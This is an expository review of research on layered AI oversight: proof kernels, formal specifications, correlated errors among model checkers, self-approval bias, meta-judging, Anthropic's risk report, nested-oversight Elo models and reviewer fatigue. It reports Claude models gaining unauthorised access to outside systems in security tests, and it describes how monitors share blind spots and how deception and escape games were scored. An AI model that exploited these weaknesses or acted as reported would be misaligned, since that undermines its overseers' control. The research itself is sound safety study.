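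Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that second checkers have shown little benefit. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error of this kind that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes the opposite, because the false proof needed two different bugs to get past two checkers, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in the current version. Both could be right, since a second checker can make deception harder without yet having caught a real attempt. The most important condition is that the second checker's design be independent, since Lean4lean shows that a checker that copies another's design can inherit its errors, even if a different person wrote the code.

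Lean's developers responded by going up a level and proving a property of the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new kernel that Anthropic's Claude models wrote under programmer Joachim Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof, checked by the official kernel, that the statements it accepts can't contradict one another, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

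The official kernel has to be right about only one proof, the one about con-leche, and con-leche can then check any number of others. A faulty official kernel could still have accepted a false proof about con-leche. People also have to trust the compiler and the other software that runs con-leche. To reduce the risk from that software, Breitner produced a second version in a different programming language, since the two sets of supporting software are unlikely to share a bug.

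In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It was built partly out of fear that AI agents would look for bugs in the kernel instead of finding real proofs. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to.

Checking the checker made the judge's task easier here because the developers could specify exactly what a correct checker does. DeepSeek has no such specification for its verifier, which must decide whether a proof in ordinary language is complete and rigorous.

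### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement attached to it, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of the theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

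That mistake would be found quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. About 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result. According to Xena, for many of the papers nobody had yet done all the checks needed to rely on the code, though there was no reason to expect failures.

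The Lean manual describes a safeguard for high-stakes cases. Someone writes the statement to be proved separately in a trusted setting, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. This prevents anyone submitting a proof from substituting a weaker statement, but the trusted statement can still be wrong.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with its informal version at a glance, but longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them. That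 is reasonable evidence against definitions that make the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out ones that make it easier to prove.

The problem is worse in ordinary software, where people rarely state precisely what they want. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications, precise statements of what the new code must do, for 500 real requests to fix or extend existing programs. In one task, a user complains that a plotting program cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires every side of the plot's frame to touch the outermost point on that side. A program can then prove that a proposed fix does this for all possible data, whereas tests cover only a few examples.

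Passing tests was a poor indicator that code was correct. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that passed hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the tasks. Ma and colleagues then had AI auditors look for inputs on which that code behaved differently from the known correct fix. Only 58.2 percent of the tasks still counted as solved after the audit, so almost a third of the fixes that passed the tests were faulty.

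The researchers also varied what help Claude received. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verification systems:

| What Claude had besides the request and the existing code | Tasks on which its code passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A proof checker, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
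| A proof checker and a correct specification | 95.1% |

A correct specification helped Claude a great deal, and most of the benefit didn't come from hinting where to make the change. A specification that Claude wrote itself didn't help at all. The proofs weren't the obstacle, since the pass rate barely changed when Ma and colleagues also required Claude to prove that its code met its own specification and required the code to match the submitted fix.

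The usual problem was an incomplete specification. In a separate test, only 56 percent of the specifications Claude wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed were correct about the functions they covered but didn't cover enough of them. Suppose a bug affects both saving and reopening a file. If the specification covers only saving, the checker will accept a valid proof for a fix that still can't reopen the file. The specification failed the audit for 92 percent of the fixes that failed the hidden tests, compared with 51 percent of the fixes that passed them.

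The 95.1 percent figure probably overstates what formal checking could do for new work. The AI agents that wrote the correct specifications had access to the known fix and the hidden tests, which a supervisor of unfinished software wouldn't have. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee a specification matches what people informally meant.

Their auditors can turn part of this question back into a mechanical one by writing a program that is plainly wrong but still satisfies the specification. The proof checker confirms that the program satisfies the specification, so the judge has to decide only whether the program does something the user wouldn't want. In the file example, an auditor could write a program that saves correctly but deletes everything on reopening. If the auditors find no such program, the judge has another all-clear, which is only as reliable as their search.

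## Studies of higher levels that repeat errors or approve without checking

A second check adds protection only if it catches errors the first one missed. The second checker may examine the work carefully and still make the same mistake (an inherited error), or it may approve the work without any examination that could have led to rejection (rubber-stamping). In both cases, the final judge sees two approvals but has little more reason for confidence than after one.

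### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10 percent get past both and the second checker adds nothing. A supervisor can't tell which of these situations applies from each checker's accuracy alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the joint failure rate in terms of p₁ and p₂, the shares of errors each checker misses, and ρ, the correlation between their misses:

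both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two checkers that each miss 10 percent, this is 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors both checkers miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Two checkers together can't miss more errors than the better one would miss by itself, however correlated their misses are. The eight verifier runs by Kong and colleagues came close to that limit because they mostly missed the same invalid proofs.

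Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, a correlation of about 0.44 would produce that result.

The formula applies to checkers of any order, but a second-order critic (C2) usually reads the first-order critique (C1) before deciding. Reading it can lower the correlation if the C2 notices a mistake in the C1's reasoning, or raise the correlation if the C2 adopts the mistake. Qwen2.5 nearly always adopted the mistake when Wen and colleagues gave it two wrong inputs.

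### Whether different models make different mistakes

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement beyond chance. If two such models match on 91 percent of questions, their agreement is halfway from 82 to 100 percent, so their similarity is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5 percent of questions, instead of the 1 percent expected by chance. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

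Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The models were all available by early 2025, and the trend may not have continued since. If it has, AI checkers will become less likely to catch what another model missed, while people will depend on them more because errors will be harder to spot.

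Similarity also makes judges more lenient. In a second experiment, nine models judged free-form answers from a range of models without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and Llama 51 percent. If each model was right as often on the free-form versions, the judge must have accepted, out of every 100 answers, at least 30 of the small Qwen model's 59 wrong ones and at least 16 of Llama's 49.

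A weaker supervisor can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model it trains. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. The supervisors were first trained on the task and reached 79.2 percent accuracy. The larger models improved from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, with the largest gains on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the supervisor's.

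### Mixing model families

One remedy for shared errors is to choose the second checker from a different family, meaning a different series of related models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of pair and dataset. The researchers took each model's verdict either from its answer or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They compared families using two kinds of probe:

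| Kind of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False claims both accept, same family | False claims both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean (difference between averages) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both probes but hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted. This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were relatively inaccurate, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without those two families, the logistic figures were 8.4 percent for both same-family and mixed pairs. The correlation also accounts for only about half of the joint errors, so reducing it by a quarter has a small effect. Individual pairs varied from 0.5 to 29 percent, so testing a particular pair is much more informative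 than knowing whether its models come from the same family.

The researchers adjusted the models' answers and mass-mean probes so that both labeled claims true equally often. Both models in a pair then accepted 13.3 percent of false claims according to their answers and 9.1 percent according to the probes. The rate was lower with the probes because they made fewer errors, even though those errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers.

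The formula gives the same result for the two checkers that each miss 10 percent. If their correlation is 0.36, together they miss 4.2 percent. Replacing one with a checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3 percent. Replacing it with one that misses only 5 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it to 2.9 percent. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that a stronger checker improved on a vote while self-checking made it worse. But a stronger checker is no solution if the work comes from the strongest model available, or if people don't yet trust the only models strong enough to check it.

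Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 8 to 37 percent of what typical pairs agreed on was false, depending on which of three datasets was used. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent was false.

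This method misses any error that two models make consistently. If both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller, their results look the same as those of two models that answer correctly. Training a checker to be consistent could therefore hide its errors from this test without removing them.

### Models that accept their own errors

Neither model in these pairs had written the claims it judged. Authorship matters more when a checker judges answers that a model wrote. Lu and colleagues compared 21 models as checkers of their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Filtering answers with a checker from another family also brought the largest gains.

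These results seem to conflict with the negligible benefit that Gorbett and colleagues found. Both findings could be true if a checker from another family is less biased towards the author's way of reasoning but still misses many of the same errors.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured models' bias towards their own errors using questions about medical images. Six open models answered questions from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong answers, and 48.5 percent of their verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

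A lenient model would accept everyone's wrong answers, so the researchers also had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without telling it who had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each author's mistakes were to accept, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if it had written the answer itself. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

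Hiding the author's identity evidently didn't remove the bias, and hiding the answer didn't help much either. A model asked to solve the problem again without seeing its earlier wrong answer gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0 percent of the time.

More rounds of checking made the problem worse. Jin, Zhao and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts and explanations as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the model approved them, while only 1.5 to 5.9 percent had become right.

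The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and they accepted far more wrong answers on medical questions than on general ones. The 71 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for other models and tasks, but all six models tended to favour their own errors.

### Making the checker look for new evidence

A model could look at the image again and still repeat its error, so Jin, Zhao and colleagues designed a check that makes it look for a specific piece of evidence. Suppose a model says that a scan shows fluid in the left lung. The check, called MirageCheck, has three stages:

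1. A fresh copy of the model answers the original question without seeing the first answer. If it says that the fluid is in the right lung, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side is the fluid?"
2. Another fresh copy answers that question from the image, without seeing either earlier answer.
3. The model compares this observation with the two answers, presented in random order, and withdraws its approval unless the observation supports the first.

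In a trial, this kind of check overturned 23.9 percent of the model's approvals of wrong answers (2,809 cases) and 12.1 percent of its approvals of right ones (1,064 cases). The full version reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

The trial version ran only when the fresh copy disagreed with the first answer, which limits how many repeated errors it could catch. It also gives supervisors a reason to prefer critiques that identify a new observation over ones that only give a new opinion.

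### Judges of judges

In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey systems in which models evaluate other models' verdicts, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. They consider the approach promising but at an early stage. The problems they list are its cost, its sensitivity to how instructions are worded, and the biases that judges and meta-judges share.

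Some of the successes in the survey are hard to interpret as better error detection. Li's group reported in 2025 that a panel of models improved precision on a benchmark of difficult judgements by more than 15 percent. The gain came from scoring verdicts and discarding those below a threshold. If a supervisor needs a verdict on every item, someone still has to judge the discarded cases.

In Meta-Rewarding, a method Wu's group published in 2025, a single model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgements. Training on the results raised the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 test from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. But a language model picks the winning answers in that test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that language models rate highly.

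Ma's group examined bias directly in 2025. According to Silva and colleagues, the group found that meta-judging was about as prone to bias as a single judge, though the order of the answers affected its verdicts somewhat less. This is roughly what the joint-failure formula predicts if the judges at both levels have similar biases.

### Managers that send work back

A reviewer can also do a lot of work without improving the result. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of five AI agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops. The critic reviewed the draft (C1), and the manager reviewed the team's work, including the critique.

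For each laptop, the researchers ran the same team twice. The manager could only comment in one run, but in the other it could require the responsible agent to revise its work up to two times. Five language models then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| Average per report | Manager could only comment | Manager could send work back |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness score | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
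| Tokens (pieces of text) processed | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Running time | 210 seconds | 282 seconds |

The manager's authority to send work back increased token use by 51.5 percent and improved none of the quality scores. The manager used that authority in 32 of the 43 runs, so it wasn't strictly rubber-stamping, but the writer mostly kept its draft and added words such as "may" and "could". The median revision preserved 88 percent of the previous text. Before any revision, the drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the reports of teams whose manager could only comment.

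Managers also had few factual errors to catch, because 85 of the 86 reports gave every technical specification correctly. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority is worth having when the manager can verify something, and harmful when it can only offer an opinion. They propose sending work back only when it fails a specific check, such as whether a claim matches its source, but they haven't tested this rule.

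The extra cost is better established than the loss of quality. The judges came from the same five models that filled the team roles, and they may all penalize hedging that readers don't mind. When two people compared the reports for 20 of the laptops, they preferred the comment-only team's report in 21 of 39 choices, excluding ties, which is close to an even split.

The experiment also gave the manager little chance to correct mistaken approvals, the critic's most dangerous errors. In the runs where the manager had authority, the critic's approval ended the work immediately, so the manager could never challenge it. The manager could overrule a critic that withheld approval, and in 13 runs it ended the work without that approval when it could still have asked for another revision.

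### Telling careful approval from rubber-stamping

A reviewer who checks carefully can still approve most of the work if most of it is good. To tell whether a reviewer is checking, a researcher needs separate approval rates for right and wrong work, as with models that check answers. If 80 out of 100 objections are valid, a careful reviewer might approve exactly those 80, while a careless one who approves 80 percent of valid and invalid objections alike would approve 16 of the 20 invalid ones.

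*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) collects human verdicts on AI-written critiques. Language models reviewed 225 records of AI agents handling customer service or data analysis tasks and flagged steps as mistaken. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then classified each objection as correct, correct about the error but badly explained, or unwarranted.

People agreed with the best AI critic on where the error was about 88 percent of the time, and on both the location and the reasoning about 65 percent. So about 23 objections in 100 identified a real error but gave an inadequate reason, and about 12 should not have been made. A reviewer who checked only whether the step contained an error would have approved all 23.

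The reviewers don't appear to have approved objections out of habit. When all three separately judged the same 15 records, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers who approved everything could not score well, because they would make no distinctions to agree on.

But Pisupati and colleagues had no independent record of which objections were right, so they couldn't measure how often people approved wrong ones. All three reviewers might have found the same false objection convincing. They also reviewed only records in which a model had flagged something, because checking the others would have meant searching for errors themselves. The study therefore doesn't show how well people judge a model's claim that a record has no errors.

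The study does suggest that judging objections can be quick when the reviewer has more information than the critic. The AI critics saw each step and what came before it, while the human reviewers could also see what happened next. The reviewers took about 20 minutes per customer service record and 30 minutes per data analysis record. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating an agent's record on a software benchmark without such help, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

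### Planted errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers approve wrong work by planting errors in it, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries and McAleese and colleagues did with code. A researcher could test a C2 the same way by giving it a critique that objects to a sound step of a proof, or one that finds no error in a proof with a known flaw, and recording how often the C2 approves the critique.

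Planted errors can also show whether two checkers fail together. If each misses 10 of 100 planted errors, they should have about one missed error in common if their failures are independent, and ten if they always fail on the same cases. A single checker would have to catch all 59 of 59 planted errors to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20.

The main weakness of this method is that whoever plants an error already knows how to recognise it, so the method doesn't test for errors that everyone overlooks. Gorbett and colleagues found a related limit when they trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. The classifier scored 0.82 on new claims from a dataset it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

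Even so, the classifier could help a supervisor decide what to review. On familiar datasets, 31 to 48 percent of the tenth of claims it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of claims chosen at random. Probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did even better, which again suggests that improving the checker's accuracy is a good way to find shared errors.

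### An outside review of a company's risk report

AI companies assess the risks of their own models, and outside groups sometimes review those assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, can be treated as a C1 of the company's models, and a review of it as a C2. The report's section on misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) makes eight main claims to support its conclusion that the risk is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

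In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that section for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

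Both verdicts were approvals, but the reasons for them are much less reassuring, because a method that gives a low-risk result regardless of the actual risk provides no evidence about that risk. If the main reason for agreeing is that the models have limited capabilities, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues, reviewing for METR, read the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version could have reasoned just as carefully and still reached a more favourable view.

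Their review still relied only on Anthropic's document, so they could find weaknesses in its argument but couldn't test it against the underlying data. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) draws on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

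This additional evidence better informed the reviewers, but the public can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, much as they would with an all-clear.

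Anthropic's report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Claude, the company's own model. The studies of self-preference are a reason to give this review less weight than an outside one, although they tested answers to questions rather than a model's judgement of its own safety.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal errors before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The AI agent that ran the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR's review, and they revealed a fourth incident.

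Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four known incidents served as an accidental test of the search, much as planted errors would, but a very small one. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would find other kinds of incidents.

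## Numerical models of what happens as levels are added

Adding a level can make oversight more or less reliable, depending on how the levels are connected. It can help if each level can catch errors the previous one missed, but it can hurt if every level has to work, because a single failure then ruins the result.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for each. Suppose a result is right only if every stage leading to it is right. If each stage is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, the result is right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵) after five stages and 35 percent of the time after ten.

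Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and an answer is accepted only if it passes every check. Each check passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A right answer is three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so each independent check triples the odds that an accepted answer is right. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3 to 1 after one check and 243 to 1 after five, at which point 99.6 percent of accepted answers are right. But only 59 percent of right answers pass all five checks, which is tolerable if the model can write another answer.

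Critiques of critiques can add chances to catch a flaw, or they can add verdicts that all have to be right. If a C1 misses a flaw in a proof, a C2 that rereads the proof may catch it. But if the judge can't follow the proof and reads only the C3, the judge believes the C2 because the C3 upheld it, believes the C1 because the C2 upheld it, and rejects the proof because the C1 objected to it.

### Checks that share blind spots

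Five checks reach 99.6 percent in the example above only if their errors are independent, as Aksu's formula assumes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the case where some wrong answers are more likely than others to pass a check. In Han's main example, half the answers are right, and the checks accept every right answer and an average of 30 percent of wrong ones. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3, similar to the correlation Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models.

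| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are right, if errors are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check removes the wrong answers that are easy to recognise. Wrong answers that reach the fifth check have already passed four, so they will probably pass the fifth too. If a tenth of wrong answers pass every check, no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above 91 percent.

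Extra checks can do harm if they also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, the first check accepts 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The sixth accepts 76 percent of the remaining right answers and 78 percent of the remaining wrong ones, because the wrong answers that have survived are so convincing. The share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 79 percent after five checks and falls to 62 percent after twenty.

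Diminishing returns follow from Han's assumption that errors differ in how easily they fool the checker. The peak at five checks depends on the particular rates Han chose. Han tested the methods only on artificial data, but other researchers have measured how much real checks overlap. For example, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found heavy overlap between language-model judges but little between a judge and a set of fixed rules.

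The information available to each level also matters. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge receives only what the judge below passes on, later judges can't have more information than earlier ones. A later judge might still reason better from the same information. But if the C2 leaves out a detail of the proof, a C3 can recover it only if it has access to the proof itself.

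### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, people start with a model they trust and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee one stronger still. A C2 is different because it judges a critique and needn't be stronger than the critique's author. The hope is similar, though, since each step is supposed to be easier than overseeing the strongest model directly.

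Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to evade oversight. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other model's is H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 percent chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one contest in 11, or 9 percent.

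Each model has a rating for general ability and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. The slope is how many points a model gains in one of these two skills for each extra point of general ability. The general gap is the strongest model's general ability rating minus the first overseer's. The domain gap is the strongest model's evading rating minus the first overseer's overseeing rating.

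Suppose both slopes are 1, the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. If the first overseer oversees the strongest model directly, their ratings in the contest are equal and the overseer wins half the time.

Adding a model halfway between them in general ability splits the oversight into two steps. The new model is 200 points worse at evading than the strongest model, so the first overseer beats it 76 percent of the time. It is also 200 points better at overseeing than the first overseer, so it beats the strongest model 76 percent of the time. Both steps succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58 percent of the time, which is more often than one direct step succeeds. With four steps, each succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time.

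If the domain gap is 400 instead, extra steps only make things worse:

| Steps | Each step, domain gap 0 | All steps, domain gap 0 | Each step, domain gap 400 | All steps, domain gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

Each step gets easier whether the domain gap is 0 or 400. With a gap of 0, an overseer wins 91 percent of the time against a model of its own general ability, so small steps are fairly safe. With a gap of 400, it wins only 50 percent of the time, so no step, however small, gives it better than even odds.

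Under the formula, two steps beat one at a general gap of 400 points only if the overseer would defeat an equally capable opponent more than about 73 percent of the time. At a gap of 800 points, the threshold is 56 percent. For gaps below about 240 points, a second step never helps, however large the overseer's advantage. An added level therefore helps only if it makes the next task easier by enough to make up for the extra chance of failure.

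Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap in general ability, or about nine for a gap of 1,500. This assumes that overseeing skill keeps improving with general ability. Their full model lets this skill level off, as it does in noughts and crosses once a player never loses. If the first overseer has reached that point, a stronger one is no better, so extra steps don't help.

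Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If two steps tend to succeed on the same occasions, both will succeed more often than the multiplied figure, although this kind of correlation makes a second checker less useful. By Aksu's bounds, two steps that each succeed 76 percent of the time could both succeed between 52 and 76 percent of the time.

The risk of failure also grows with repeated use. If a whole chain of oversight works 99 percent of the time and developers use it 69 times, it has about an even chance of failing at least once.

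### What the oversight games measured

To estimate real slopes and ratings, Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games against one another, though one model sat out each of two games. In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is arguing for the right answer. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden opponent through discussion. The other two involve finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code and stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results, then calculated the best success rate that any number of steps could achieve at a general gap of 400:

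| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Escape scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post by the same researchers summarising the work, adds that success falls to about zero at a gap of around 1,000.

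Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates for nested oversight rather than measuring them. The models played only single steps, and the calculation assumes that the steps in a chain are independent. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points, so the estimates at a gap of 400 points assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the tested range.

In the code game, the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50 percent against the weakest overseers. The estimate that oversight would succeed only 10 percent of the time comes from extending a steep line for attackers' performance. The line was steep because stronger models more often managed to write a hidden flaw that worked. Working flaws written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. If attackers soon produce a working flaw nearly every time, the line should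 flatten, and the estimate would be too pessimistic.

Other features of the games could make the estimates too optimistic. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, but a model trained to deceive might do it better. The hidden flaws only had to get past automated tests and a model's review, and people would often have found them obvious. Debate relies on the two debaters opposing each other instead of cooperating to mislead the judge.

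The contests provide evidence about single steps among models available in early 2025. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did. Overseers also improved faster than their opponents in Mafia and the escape scenario, but more slowly in the code game. These measured differences suggest that the value of extra steps will depend on the task. The formula, rather than the measurements, implies that every game has some best number of steps, and that one step is best when the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent.

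### A reviewer who gets tired

In the models so far, each checker has a fixed reliability. But a person who settles disputes all day may become less reliable, and each new level can add to the disputes that person has to settle.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates human oversight of AI agents that take actions such as deleting files. A guard program gives each action a risk score and escalates the riskier ones to a person. The simulated person judges perfectly for a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. If the person tires after 25 reviews, for example, the 45th is 60 percent reliable.

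If the guard escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer approves them. The share of dangerous actions that get through is therefore U-shaped in the number of cases escalated:

| Reviews before the person tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
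|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The U-shape follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. A reviewer who stayed perfect would catch everything if the guard escalated everything. The data are the guard's risk scores for 125 difficult actions that Turan chose and labelled personally. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, so the best escalation rates in the table are a poor guide for a real system.

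By Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so reviewing a dangerous action is always better than letting it through. Reviewing harmless actions can make the system less safe because it uses up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones to the end of the queue would never reduce safety. But that order isn't always possible when an agent is waiting for permission to act.

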